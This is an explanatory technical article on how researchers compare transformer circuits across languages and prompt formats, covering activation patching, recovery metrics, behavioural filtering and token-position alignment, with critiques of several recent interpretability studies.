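# Measuring circuit overlap across prompt conditions and languages

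## What a circuit is and what it would mean for two to be the same

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by analysing its internal calculations. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a subset of a model's parts that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on a narrow task, such as picking a verb that agrees with its subject. Researchers usually find a circuit with prompts in one language and one wording. The model may do the task differently in Spanish, in another sentence frame, or when the answer has to be a number instead of a yes or no. Each way of posing the task is a condition, and measuring circuit overlap means comparing the circuits from two or more conditions.

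Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, noted that some studies find language-specific representations inside multilingual models, while others find good transfer between languages that have little in common on the surface. Some of this disagreement probably arises because "the same mechanism" can mean several things.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, an entry in a table learned in training, and each layer of the model then updates it in turn. After the last layer, the transformer returns a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

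Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward block). Attention heads move information between positions. Each head takes a weighted mix of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The weights are called the head's attention pattern. The MLP works on each position separately, passing the vector through a bank of neurons and adding the result back. In "The keys on the cabinet", the model has to predict the next word from the vector at "cabinet". That vector at first contains no information about the plural subject, so an attention head has to bring that information there.

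The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Because components only ever add to it, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write the logits as a plain sum, if one leaves aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

logits = (embedding of the last token + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs) × unembedding matrix

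The unembedding matrix converts a vector into one score per vocabulary token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, each head writes to a comparatively small subspace of them, and two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap.

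The same additive structure lets researchers draw the model as a network. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) treat the attention heads and MLPs as nodes. An edge from one node to a later one represents the earlier node's output as one term in the later node's input. Every node has an edge to everything downstream of it, so even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, has 32,491 edges. A circuit contains a small fraction of these edges.

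The best-known example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and they traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that a name occurs twice, others suppress attention to the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. They listed the circuit's parts and explained what each one does. Automated search methods produce only the list, which is one reason two circuits can have matching lists and still differ in what they compute.

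### Patching one activation

The evidence that a node belongs in a circuit comes mostly from activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run and measures the change in the output. For subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues pair a clean prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", with a corrupted prompt such as "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The two prompts differ only in the number of the subject.

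A convenient measure is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Patching then takes three runs, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes the same procedure for factual prompts. The values here are invented.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every head and MLP. The logit difference is +3.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. The difference is −2.
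3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one chosen head at "cabinet" with the stored clean output, and let all later components compute as usual. The difference is now +1.

The patch recovered three of the five points separating the corrupted run from the clean one, or 60%. This head evidently carries a good share of the information about the subject's number. Repeating the third run for each head and MLP gives every component a score, and a researcher can use these scores to start assembling a circuit.

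Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch can only expose components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A head that promotes verbs as the next word equally on both prompts scores zero, even if the prediction depends on it. The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run shows which activations are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run shows which ones are necessary for it. If two heads are redundant, corrupting either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who patches single heads only in that direction will miss both. Two circuits can therefore differ just because the teams that found them patched in opposite directions.

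Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts used in the experiment. A circuit found with English prompts of a certain form is therefore established only for prompts of that form, and testing whether it holds for Spanish requires another experiment.

### Four claims in one phrase

Suppose a researcher finds one agreement circuit with English prompts and another with Spanish prompts in the same model. Saying that the model uses the same mechanism in both languages could mean any of the following.

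- *Shared components*: the heads and MLPs that matter in English are the ones that matter in Spanish.
- *Shared wiring*: the same edges connect them.
- *Sufficiency*: the English circuit is enough for Spanish. With corrupted activations everywhere outside the English circuit, the model still chooses the right Spanish verb.
- *Exchangeable content*: the number signal from an English run, inserted into a Spanish run, changes the Spanish verb in the way the signal predicts.

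Researchers usually score overlap in components and wiring by intersection over union (IoU), the number of shared items divided by the number of items in either set. They measure sufficiency by faithfulness, the share of the difference between the model's clean and corrupted runs that remains when only the circuit runs on clean activations. One circuit may be sufficient for another's task even if the reverse is false. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country of a capital with one for naming the category of a thing (diamonds are gems) and found a node IoU of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories, and they think this is probably because the category circuit is much larger. To test whether two circuits' content is exchangeable, researchers use an interchange intervention, or swap, in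 which they predict the answer in advance and then patch activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

Exchangeable content does not follow from the other three claims, as a toy model shows. The model has one attention head, H, and one MLP, M. H copies two numbers, *a* and *b*, from the subject noun to the last position. For English nouns, *a* encodes grammatical number (+1 for plural, −1 for singular) and *b* is 0. For Spanish nouns, *b* encodes it in the same way and *a* is 0. M adds 4*a* to the logit difference between "are" and "is", and 4*b* to the difference between "están" and "está".

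This model gets every verb right in both languages. It uses H, M and the same edges in each, so the English circuit is also the Spanish circuit and suffices for Spanish. Suppose we take H's output from an English run with a plural subject, (+1, 0), and put it into a Spanish run with a singular subject, where H had produced (0, −1). The difference between "están" and "está" goes from −4 to 0, whereas it would go to +4 if the content were exchangeable. The swap replaces the Spanish signal with one that has no effect on Spanish verbs.

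The sufficiency test could not have detected this. A circuit is a set of places in the model, and the test keeps those places on clean Spanish activations throughout, so it never mixes the English code with the Spanish code. H's attention pattern would not help either, since H attends to the subject in both languages. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that which tokens a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves. Something like the toy model seems to occur in practice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites tracing work by Franco and colleagues in which the same name mover head carried entirely different internal signals under different templates (fixed sentence frames filled with each example's words), while its overall role stayed the same.

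A second toy model gives the opposite result. Head H1 writes the subject's number into a coordinate, *a*, only for English nouns, and head H2 writes it into the same coordinate only for Spanish nouns. M adds 4*a* to both logit differences and is the only component the two circuits share. The English circuit fails on Spanish because H2 lies outside it and writes the corrupted number. But replacing the value of *a* that reaches M in a Spanish singular run with the value from an English plural run changes the Spanish logit difference from −4 to +4. The two different heads perform the same function, and M can use the output of either.

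In real models, different components can play the same role. Wang and colleagues found backup name mover heads, which normally do not copy the name to the output but take over when an experimenter disables the regular ones. Zhang and colleagues compared an English-only and a Chinese-only model on the same name task and found largely similar sequences of roles. The two models share no components, so their circuits can only be the same in what the components do.

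Makou and colleagues provide the most systematic case. They kept one copying task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, extracting 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges. But edges from one frequency band's circuit also helped on the other bands, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest, and swaps between bands worked. To test whether their procedure could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers in which two cues triggered different rules, and confirmed by direct ablation that the rules used different components. The procedure detected the split. Their failure to find a similar split between rare and common tokens is therefore fairly convincing for this task and these small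 models.

### Why the distinction has practical weight

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) write that interpretability findings, causal interventions and alignment methods may carry over from one language to another if shared circuitry implements the computation across languages. Otherwise, an analysis or intervention developed in one language may fail in another. In patching experiments in 29 languages, they found partly shared agreement heads among languages whose verbs change with person and number, and much less similarity where verbs do not change.

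Which results transfer from one language to the other depends on which claim is true. In the first toy model, which has a perfect overlap score, disabling H destroys agreement in both languages, so someone who learned from English prompts which head to disable could apply that to Spanish. A steering vector, a direction added to the activations to push the output one way, would not transfer, because raising *a* makes English verbs plural but leaves Spanish verbs unchanged. In the second toy model, the steering vector would transfer but the choice of head would not, because raising *a* makes verbs plural in both languages, while disabling H1 breaks agreement only in English.

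Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, tried steering on Google's Gemma 2B. One attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect on the verb in English and also mattered in Spanish. They extracted the main direction along which the head's output varied on English sentences. Adding this direction to the head's output on Spanish sentences turned singular verb predictions into plural ones, and subtracting it did the reverse. This result is more direct evidence of exchangeable content than any overlap score could be, although adding a direction is a cruder operation than swapping an activation. The evidence also comes from only two languages, which are fairly similar, and the Spanish sentences were modeled on the English ones.

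Two circuits may share some parts and differ in others. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models that grade text with either a rating from 1 to 5 or a label such as Yes or No. Its hypothesis is that a shared core evaluates the text and a separate, format-specific part turns the result into the required answer. If that is right, a correction to the core would affect both formats, while a correction to a format-specific part would affect only one.

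### The order of a comparison

A comparison starts with the prompts and ends with the swaps, and an early mistake passes into everything after it. If the Spanish prompts pose a slightly different task, for instance, a low overlap may reflect the task and have nothing to do with the language. Gidi and colleagues accordingly filter their prompts first, then patch, then compare the heads that matter, and only then check whether the shared heads attend to the same parts of the sentence. A full comparison goes further:

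1. Pose the same task in every condition and confirm that the model can do it in each.
2. Match token positions by what they do in the sentence, such as subject or verb.
3. Find a circuit in each condition, with the same method and the same required faithfulness.
4. Score the overlap of nodes and edges, and set it against the overlap that unrelated circuits of the same sizes would show and the overlap between repeated searches within one condition.
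5. Run each condition's circuit on the other condition, in both directions.
6. Swap activations between conditions, with the expected answer written down beforehand.

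## Setting the same task in each language or prompt format

The clean and corrupted prompts together determine what a patching experiment tests, so translating a set of prompts is not enough to set the same task in another language. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". If the other prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching picks out the components that deal with the landmark. If it is the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching picks out the components that register which language the text is in. If one prompt ends in "in the city of" and the other in "in the country of", patching locates the part that determines which fact about the building the model recalls. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also write that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task.

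### What has to match

Clean and corrupted prompts have to differ in the same way in every condition, including which word is changed. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reports that, on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, patching missed most of the name mover heads when the second mention of the repeated name was changed. When the first mention and the other name were changed instead, almost every variant of the method found all three heads. A team that changed one word in English and a word with a different role in Spanish could get a similar discrepancy and wrongly attribute it to the language.

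Some languages make an exact match impossible. English marks number only on the noun in "the key" and "the keys", while Spanish also marks it on the article ("la llave", "las llaves"), so the Spanish signal enters at two positions. Using pronouns as subjects avoids this, since a single word carries the whole contrast. The corruption method should also be the same in every condition. The same paper recommends replacing a word with a similar one, and adding random noise to its embedding only when no suitable replacement exists. In a multilingual study, some languages might need noise while others don't, and noise disrupts the model in ways that a replacement does not.

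The competing answers should also be matched across conditions, especially when the formats differ. Suppose a model grades essays with Yes or No in one condition and with a number from 1 to 5 in the other. Comparing the logits of "5" and "1" measures roughly the same judgement as comparing "Yes" and "No", but comparing "5" and "4" measures a finer one. In the multiple-choice science questions of *MIB*, some corrupted prompts change only the answer letters or the order of the options. Comparing the original prompt with one of these mainly isolates how the model connects an answer to its letter, because the science stays the same. That would be a poor basis for comparison with a format in which the model writes the answer out.

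Prompt structure is hardest to match across many languages. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) built templates with the same slots for fifteen languages and three constructions. The constructions were verb agreement ("The man near the cabinet is"), pronoun gender ("James lied because he"), and the contrast between "I know that she saw the" and "I know what she saw", the second of which can end there. Chinese has no grammatical number, so the agreement test excludes it, and only seven languages appear in all three constructions. German and Dutch put the verb at the end of an embedded clause, so the team left out the verb position for those two languages in the third construction.

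They also included two controls that are easy to copy. One keeps the sentence but replaces the answers with unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run". The other applies an intervention learned on one construction to a different construction. If the intervention works equally well there, it probably captures something more general than the grammar being studied.

A researcher who does not want to write templates can start from *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a collection of 128,321 agreement pairs in 101 languages, 90 of which have pairs for subject-verb number. The collection is weighted heavily towards Indo-European languages. Each pair is minimal only within its own language, so the researcher still has to match sentences across languages.

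Vocabulary can create a spurious difference too. Makou and colleagues found that circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger than those for common tokens, even though the two worked interchangeably. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also produced different circuits that transferred broadly. Spanish words are probably rarer than their English translations in most models' training data, and that alone could lower a structural overlap score. A difference in the mix of examples could also lower it. Standard methods return one circuit per dataset, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that they can merge two mechanisms into one circuit when the dataset contains examples of both. If half of the English prompts have a relative clause and only a tenth of the Spanish ones do, the two circuits may combine the same mechanisms in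 different proportions.

Finally, the model has to be able to do the task. Mueller and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gets 92% of the name-completion prompts right but only 3% of the science questions, so a science circuit found in that model would account for almost no correct answers. They add that the model should do well on the corrupted prompts too. Boguraev and colleagues checked accuracy for each template and found it was at least 90% on 115 of 128.

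### Keeping only the prompts the model gets right

Before patching, researchers usually discard examples the model gets wrong, a step called behavioural filtering. If the model predicts "is" after both "The key on the cabinet" and "The keys on the cabinet", its two runs may barely differ, and a patch has little to restore. Averaging over many such pairs adds noise to every head's score.

However, the filter can remove a much larger share of prompts for one model or language than for another. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models check worked arithmetic, keeps a pair only if the model gives the right verdict on both prompts. Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B did so on nearly all of the randomly generated pairs, while the general-purpose Qwen-2.5-1.5B did so on about 60%. Two languages in a single model can differ in the same way, so the remaining English prompts may resemble the full set while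 those in a language the model knows less well may be only the easy ones.

The examples kept because the model answers them correctly are probably also the ones on which two conditions look most alike. The best evidence comes from *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. On name completion in GPT-2 small, one hand-built and three automatically found circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right. On the prompts it got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only 11.4% to 41.7% of the time (with average activations in place of everything outside the circuit). The hand-built circuit failed to reproduce about 85% of the model's errors, despite a faithfulness of 0.956.

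The missing errors depended on parts of the model outside the circuit. Zhang, Geng and colleagues added 63 combinations of an attention head and a token position to the hand-built circuit, which raised the share of reproduced errors from 14% to 75% and lowered agreement on correct prompts by only 0.41 percentage points. Some of the added heads read the object in the sentence, which should be irrelevant to the choice of name. Giving those heads information from a sentence about a "snack" in place of the original object restored the right name in 107 of 137 newly reproduced errors. If English and Spanish share the core of a circuit but differ in such influences outside it, filtering removes many of the examples that would reveal the difference. This is an inference, since the experiment did not compare languages.

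Errors can come from the same machinery as correct answers. Many are close calls, so a circuit can easily flip the answer. On multiple-choice science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with the model on 80.0% of correct prompts and 54.9% of errors. Among correct prompts that were as close as the errors, agreement was 46.7%. On name completion, however, a gap remained in every configuration after this matching. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) compared a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers from Llama3-8B. The wrong answers involved more of the relevant neurons on average, but these neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less. Filtering out errors would hide little there, because right and wrong answers seem to use the same neurons.

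Filtering still makes sense if the paper reports how many prompts remained in each condition and how confident the model was on them. With translated prompts, researchers can keep only the items the model gets right in both languages. This makes the two sets comparable but selects even more strongly for easy cases. Zhang, Geng and colleagues recommend sorting prompts by whether the model answers them correctly before the analysis, then reporting results for each group. A cross-language study with enough errors could do the same for its overlap scores.

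### Agreement in 29 languages

Gidi and colleagues combined most of these choices in one study. They took verbs for 33 languages from UniMorph, a database of inflected word forms, and added Chinese from another source. Every prompt follows the pattern "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", translated into each language, and the model has to produce the verb form. The pattern keeps the clean and corrupted prompts aligned, but it looks more like a grammar exercise than a sentence, and they caution that the results may not apply to ordinary text.

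They tested four contrasts in both directions: I and you (singular), I and he, we and they, he and they. They filtered prompts by how each model splits verbs into tokens and by the model's behaviour, then kept a language for a given model if at least 50 prompts remained. Of the 29 languages left, 24 change the verb in the tested contrasts, four (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish) do not, and English changes it only in the two contrasts that include "he". The six models, from five families, were BLOOM-7B1, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B.

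For each contrast, they ran 50 prompts and patched one attention head at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run. They did not patch the MLPs. This produced a heatmap for each language, contrast and direction, with one score per head. To compare two languages in the same model, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the absolute values of the two languages' head scores.

### Two measures of recovery

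The scores themselves can measure different things. Gidi and colleagues used two formulas. *Target-logit recovery* is the rise in the logit of the clean answer:

target-logit recovery = average over prompts of (logit of the clean answer in the patched run − logit of the clean answer in the corrupted run)

*Minimal-pair recovery* looks at the gap between the two competing verb forms. Let D be the average logit of the clean form minus the average logit of the corrupted form. Then

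minimal-pair recovery = (D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is the share that came to 60% in the first patching example.

In an example with the Spanish verb *comer* (to eat), the clean prompt uses "tú" (answer "comes") and the corrupted prompt uses "yo" (answer "como"). Suppose D is again +3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. Patching head A raises the logit of "comes" by 1 and lowers that of "como" by 1, while patching head B raises both by 1. Both heads have a target-logit recovery of 1, but the minimal-pair recovery is 2/5 = 0.4 for head A and 0 for head B, because raising both logits equally leaves D unchanged. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* favors logit differences for this reason, and gives the example of a head that boosts every name in the name-completion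 task.

Probability, a third option, is riskier for comparing languages. It cannot fall below zero, so if the corrupted run gives the right answer a probability of 0.03, a head that suppresses that answer can lower it by at most 0.03. The same paper describes a known suppressing head that went undetected for this reason. An identical head could be easy to detect in another language where the starting probability was higher.

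Minimal-pair recovery, unlike target-logit recovery, needs two different answers. Swedish uses "talar" for every person, so D is always zero and the formula can't measure recovery. Target-logit recovery can still be computed, and it measures how far the patch restores the logit that "talar" had with the original pronoun. Gidi and colleagues therefore used it for every comparison involving non-conjugating languages. They acknowledge that the heads it finds in such cases may support the prediction without encoding agreement.

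### What the similarity scores support

Among conjugating languages, the mean Pearson correlation under minimal-pair recovery was 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.32. It was highest, at 0.69, for patches from "I" to "you" and lowest, at 0.50, for patches from "they" to "we". In each pair, the second pronoun is the one in the clean (uncorrupted) prompt.

The correlations vary widely, and a pair of languages one standard deviation below the mean correlates at only 0.27. The 11,622 comparisons are far from independent because they come from only 24 languages and six models. Still, the mean correlation was positive for every contrast and in both directions, and the pattern did not depend on a few closely related languages.

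Similarity was lower and more variable under target-logit recovery than under the minimal-pair formula. The division in that formula cannot explain the difference, because it uses the same number for every head in a heatmap and Pearson correlation ignores a common scale. The higher similarity must come from subtracting the competing form, which removes heads like B. This fits the authors' interpretation that languages share the machinery for choosing an inflection more than the machinery for predicting the verb in general.

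Under target-logit recovery, similarity was low between conjugating and non-conjugating languages, and also among the non-conjugating languages. English became more similar to the conjugating languages in the third person singular, where its verbs change form. This shift appeared in all six models, but it was largest in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM-7B1 and only slight in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The English comparison is the best controlled in the study because the language and template stay fixed.

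Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends on whether a language has to carry out the same grammatical operation. Noise could also explain part of the pattern. Where the verb does not change, patching may have little to restore, and the heatmap may be mostly noise. A noisy heatmap would correlate weakly with any other, even a second one for the same language. Comparing two Swedish heatmaps from separate samples of prompts would test this, but the paper reports no such comparison for any language. It had enough prompts to do so, since it used only 50 of the roughly 1,500 that survived on average for each combination of language and model. Without this comparison, the mean correlation of 0.59 is also hard to interpret. It would indicate almost complete sharing if two samples of Spanish correlated at 0.65, but a substantial difference if they correlated at 0.95.

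Using absolute values is also a problem because it treats a head that promotes the right answer as similar to one that suppresses it. If four heads score 0.6, 0.3, −0.3 and 0 in one language and 0.6, −0.3, 0.3 and 0 in another, the correlation is 0.2 with the signs and 1 without them. Gidi and colleagues chose absolute values because they wanted to compare where the important heads are, regardless of the direction of their effect. That is a legitimate aim, but it supports only a claim about location. Ferrando and Costa-jussà reported signs for Gemma 2B, where two heads promoted the correct verb and a third suppressed it in both English and Spanish. The signs may well agree in the larger study too, and publishing the signed correlations would show whether they do.

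The attention analysis is meant to show that shared heads also do similar work. For each head, Gidi and colleagues measured how much attention goes to the pronoun, to the infinitive and to everything else, and these profiles had a mean similarity of about 0.93 across languages. However, they compared only heads that were among the top 20 in both languages, so the figure doesn't cover the heads that differ. It is also less impressive than it looks, because even profiles that they describe as a stark contrast score high on this kind of measure. Under target-logit recovery, the average profile of conjugating languages puts 0.291 of the attention on the pronoun and 0.685 on other tokens, against 0.177 and 0.762 in non-conjugating languages, yet the two profiles have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. Individual heads vary more than averages do, but high scores are still easy to get when there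 are only three categories and one takes most of the attention.

The choice of Pearson correlation also matters. Gidi and colleagues tried cosine similarity, Spearman correlation and the Jaccard overlap of the top 20 heads as well, and found that Pearson and cosine gave the most stable results. Spearman was noisier, as expected, because it uses only ranks and most of the ranked heads have almost no effect. Jaccard captured some of the shared structure but compressed the scores into a narrower range and ignored how important each head was. They preferred Pearson partly because it separated strong from weak overlap most clearly, which is a poor reason if the size of that separation is in question.

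Just a few heads can also make the Pearson correlation high. Suppose one head in a 1,000-head model scores 0.6 in both languages, while the rest have unrelated random scores with a standard deviation of 0.01. The correlation between absolute scores is then about 0.9, although the two top-20 lists will typically share only one or two heads. If that one head accounts for most of the effect, 0.9 fairly describes where the effect lies, but it gives almost no information about the rest of the circuit.

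## Matching token positions when languages tokenize differently

Activation patching overwrites an activation at one token position, so anyone comparing two languages has to decide which positions correspond. The easiest rule is to count tokens from the start of the prompt, but it often fails. In the invented pair below, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) keeps the English subject as one token and splits the Spanish subject into three.

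| Position | English token | Role | Spanish token | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Now | adverb | Ah | adverb |
| 2 | the | article | ora | adverb |
| 3 | bakers | **subject** | los | article |
| 4 | here | place | pan | **subject** |
| 5 | | | ader | **subject** |
| 6 | | | os | **subject** |
| 7 | | | aquí | place |

The model should continue with "are" in English and "están" in Spanish. The corrupted prompts are "Now the baker here" and "Ahora el panadero aquí". The word "panadero" splits into three tokens, pan|ader|o, so the clean and corrupted prompts have the same length within each language.

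Suppose the model uses the same heads in both languages to carry grammatical number from the subject noun to the last position. Patching position 3 in English replaces "bakers" and recovers, say, 80% of the clean answer. Patching position 3 in Spanish replaces the article "los", which also marks number, and might recover 20%. A researcher could easily take this gap as a sign of different mechanisms, although the two scores come from patching different words. The mistake isn't obvious because the Spanish score isn't zero.

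Tokenization can also make a task impossible for one model and easy for another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) used prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. GPT-2 small got all of them right and Llama-3-8B got none. Llama's tokenizer splits a year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so the model has presumably never seen one two-digit token followed by another.

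### Discarding examples that do not line up

Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs whose clean and corrupted forms are identical except for the last token. In Spanish, *meter* (to put) passes because its "yo" and "tú" forms are met|o and met|es. The prompt includes "met", and the model has to choose between "o" and "es". *Esconder* (to hide) also passes, with es|con|do and es|con|des, as does *comer*, whose two forms are single tokens. *Conocer* (to know) fails because con|oz|co and con|oces diverge at the second token and have different lengths.

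A looser rule could keep *conocer* by ending the prompt at "con" and comparing the logits of "oz" and "oces". The prompts would still align, but the contrast would include a change in the stem as well as the ending.

The filter removes verbs for which changing the person alters any token before the last, probably including many irregular verbs. However, it keeps a common irregular verb if each of its two forms is a single token, and it drops a regular verb if the tokenizer splits the two forms in different places. The remaining verbs probably over-represent those with a constant stem and a detachable ending. If the model handles such verbs especially uniformly, the filter makes languages look more alike than they are.

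Five of the 34 initial languages dropped out in every model: Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh. Gidi and colleagues do not separate losses due to tokenization from losses due to wrong answers. Slovenian and Ukrainian have close relatives among the languages that remained, so their grammar is probably not why they dropped out. Irish and Welsh normally put the verb before the subject, while the template puts the pronoun first, so those prompts may have been unusual input for the models.

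BLOOM and the two Llama models also had more gaps in coverage than the other three models. Because the filter depends on the tokenizer, two models may keep different verbs even in the same language. The filter was not needed in non-conjugating languages like Swedish, so comparing them with conjugating languages partly means comparing unfiltered verbs with filtered ones.

### Patching one token per prompt or per word

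Every prompt has a last token, so a researcher who patches only there never has to discard anything. This works for the late part of a circuit, after the number information has reached the last token, but it misses whatever happens at other positions. In the invented pair, a head that combines the article and the noun at "bakers" would get no score, because the patch doesn't change its output there. Patches in the earliest layers would also score close to zero, since no information from the subject has reached the last token yet.

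The last token doesn't always have the same role either. Gidi and colleagues measure where heads attend from the last token before the prediction, which is the pronoun for *comer* but the stem "met" for *meter*. A language whose verbs are mostly single tokens could therefore show a different attention profile from one whose verbs split, even if the model handles agreement identically in both.

Patching the last token of each word covers more of the sentence. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) give the best reason to do this in *From Tokens to Words*. They inserted the vector from the last token of a multi-token English word into a prompt asking Llama2-7B to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the whole word in 64% of cases. They also trained a classifier to tell real words from shuffled fragments. It reached 89% accuracy using the last token, but only 61% using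 the second-to-last token of longer words, so the complete word seems to be recognized at its last token.

The method is less reliable in the first few layers, before the model has combined the word's tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that most words became readable after three to five layers, but some took up to 15. About 23% of the multi-token words never became readable. Their test may have missed some of these words, but in a language the model handles less well, the share that never becomes readable could easily be higher.

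Where a language marks number also matters. In the Spanish example, the last token "os" already carries the plural at the input. Swahili marks number at the beginning of the noun, as in "mtu" (person) and "watu" (people). If a tokenizer splits these into m|tu and wa|tu, the last token is the same in both prompts, and patching it at the input changes nothing. Patching the last token would then reveal the number signal at the first layer in Spanish but several layers later in Swahili.

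### Matching spans by role

Role alignment matches tokens by what they do in the sentence. Haklay and colleagues built it into circuit discovery with what they call a schema, which divides every prompt into consecutive named spans. In their example, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both belong to the span "Subject", although the second has more tokens. The procedure has four steps:

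1. Score every edge between actual token positions, using attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation that estimates the effect of many patches at once.
2. For each pair of spans, add up the scores of all edges that connect the same two components and run from a token in one span to a token in the other.
3. Average these sums over the prompts and build a circuit from the highest-scoring connections, treating each span as a single position.
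4. To test the circuit on a prompt, translate each connection back into all the token-level edges it stands for.

Written as a formula, for components *u* and *v* and spans A and B:

span score of (*u* in A → *v* in B) = average over prompts of Σ score(*u* at *i* → *v* at *j*), for all tokens *i* in A and *j* in B

In three tasks across GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, the resulting circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position. But finding them means searching more edges. On the name-completion prompts, GPT-2 small has about 590,000 edges when every position has its own, roughly 18 times as many as when position is ignored.

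Summing the scores of token-level edges favours long spans. If the subject has one token in English and three in Spanish, its connection to a single-token verb sums one edge in English and three in Spanish. A connection between two three-token spans sums nine edges. Averaging the scores penalises long spans, because it shrinks an effect that only one of the tokens carries. Because span lengths vary, two circuits with the same number of span-level connections can also contain different numbers of token-level edges, so anyone comparing circuits of equal size has to state which count they used.

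Haklay and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to decide where spans begin and end. On the year task, Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one span, whereas the human schema separated the century from the last two digits. Small circuits built on Claude's coarser schema were less faithful. When the researchers also told Claude which tokens most affected the prediction, it separated the digits too. Fixing one schema for all languages in advance would be safer for comparing them, because adapting the schema to each language could itself produce differences.

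The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues had to split the name-completion prompts into two datasets, depending on which name came first. Word order varies much more between languages. English has "the red car" and Spanish has "el coche rojo", so a schema with separate spans for adjective and noun cannot cover both. A single span for the whole phrase would cover both, but it would mix the two words' signals. Each language could instead have its own schema, but information in these models flows only from earlier to later tokens, so a connection from object to verb can exist in a language that puts the verb last but not in English. An overlap score should treat such connections separately.

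### Patching or averaging a whole span

A simpler way to use spans is to patch all the subject's tokens at once. This captures information about grammatical number wherever it is in the word, so the researcher doesn't have to know when the model finishes assembling it. But the result no longer shows which token mattered, and the patch moves everything that differs between the two words. That is acceptable if the clean and corrupted words differ only in grammatical number and have the same token count.

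A swap between the two invented prompts is harder because one vector has to replace three, or three have to replace one. Averaging the three Spanish vectors produces one vector of the right size but weakens the signal. If "os" carries number as +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the other two tokens carry nothing, the average carries only +1/3 or −1/3. Averaging also mixes in "pan" and "ader", producing a vector that the model may never produce by itself, which could disturb later layers for reasons unrelated to number. In the other direction, inserting the vector for "bakers" at "os" leaves "pan" and "ader" in place, and later tokens can still attend to them.

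### What is lost by ignoring position

Most automatic methods avoid these choices by summing each edge's scores over all positions. Haklay and colleagues identified two errors this causes, and both can affect languages unequally.

Scores with opposite signs can cancel when they are summed across token positions. Suppose an edge scores +3 at the noun in both English and Spanish, and −3 at the article in Spanish. It totals 3 in English and 0 in Spanish, so it enters only the English circuit, even though its score at the noun is the same in both languages. Haklay and colleagues ranked edges for name completion in GPT-2 small, once with cancellation and once without. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their edges, while lists made by the same method from different samples of data differed in 3.9%.

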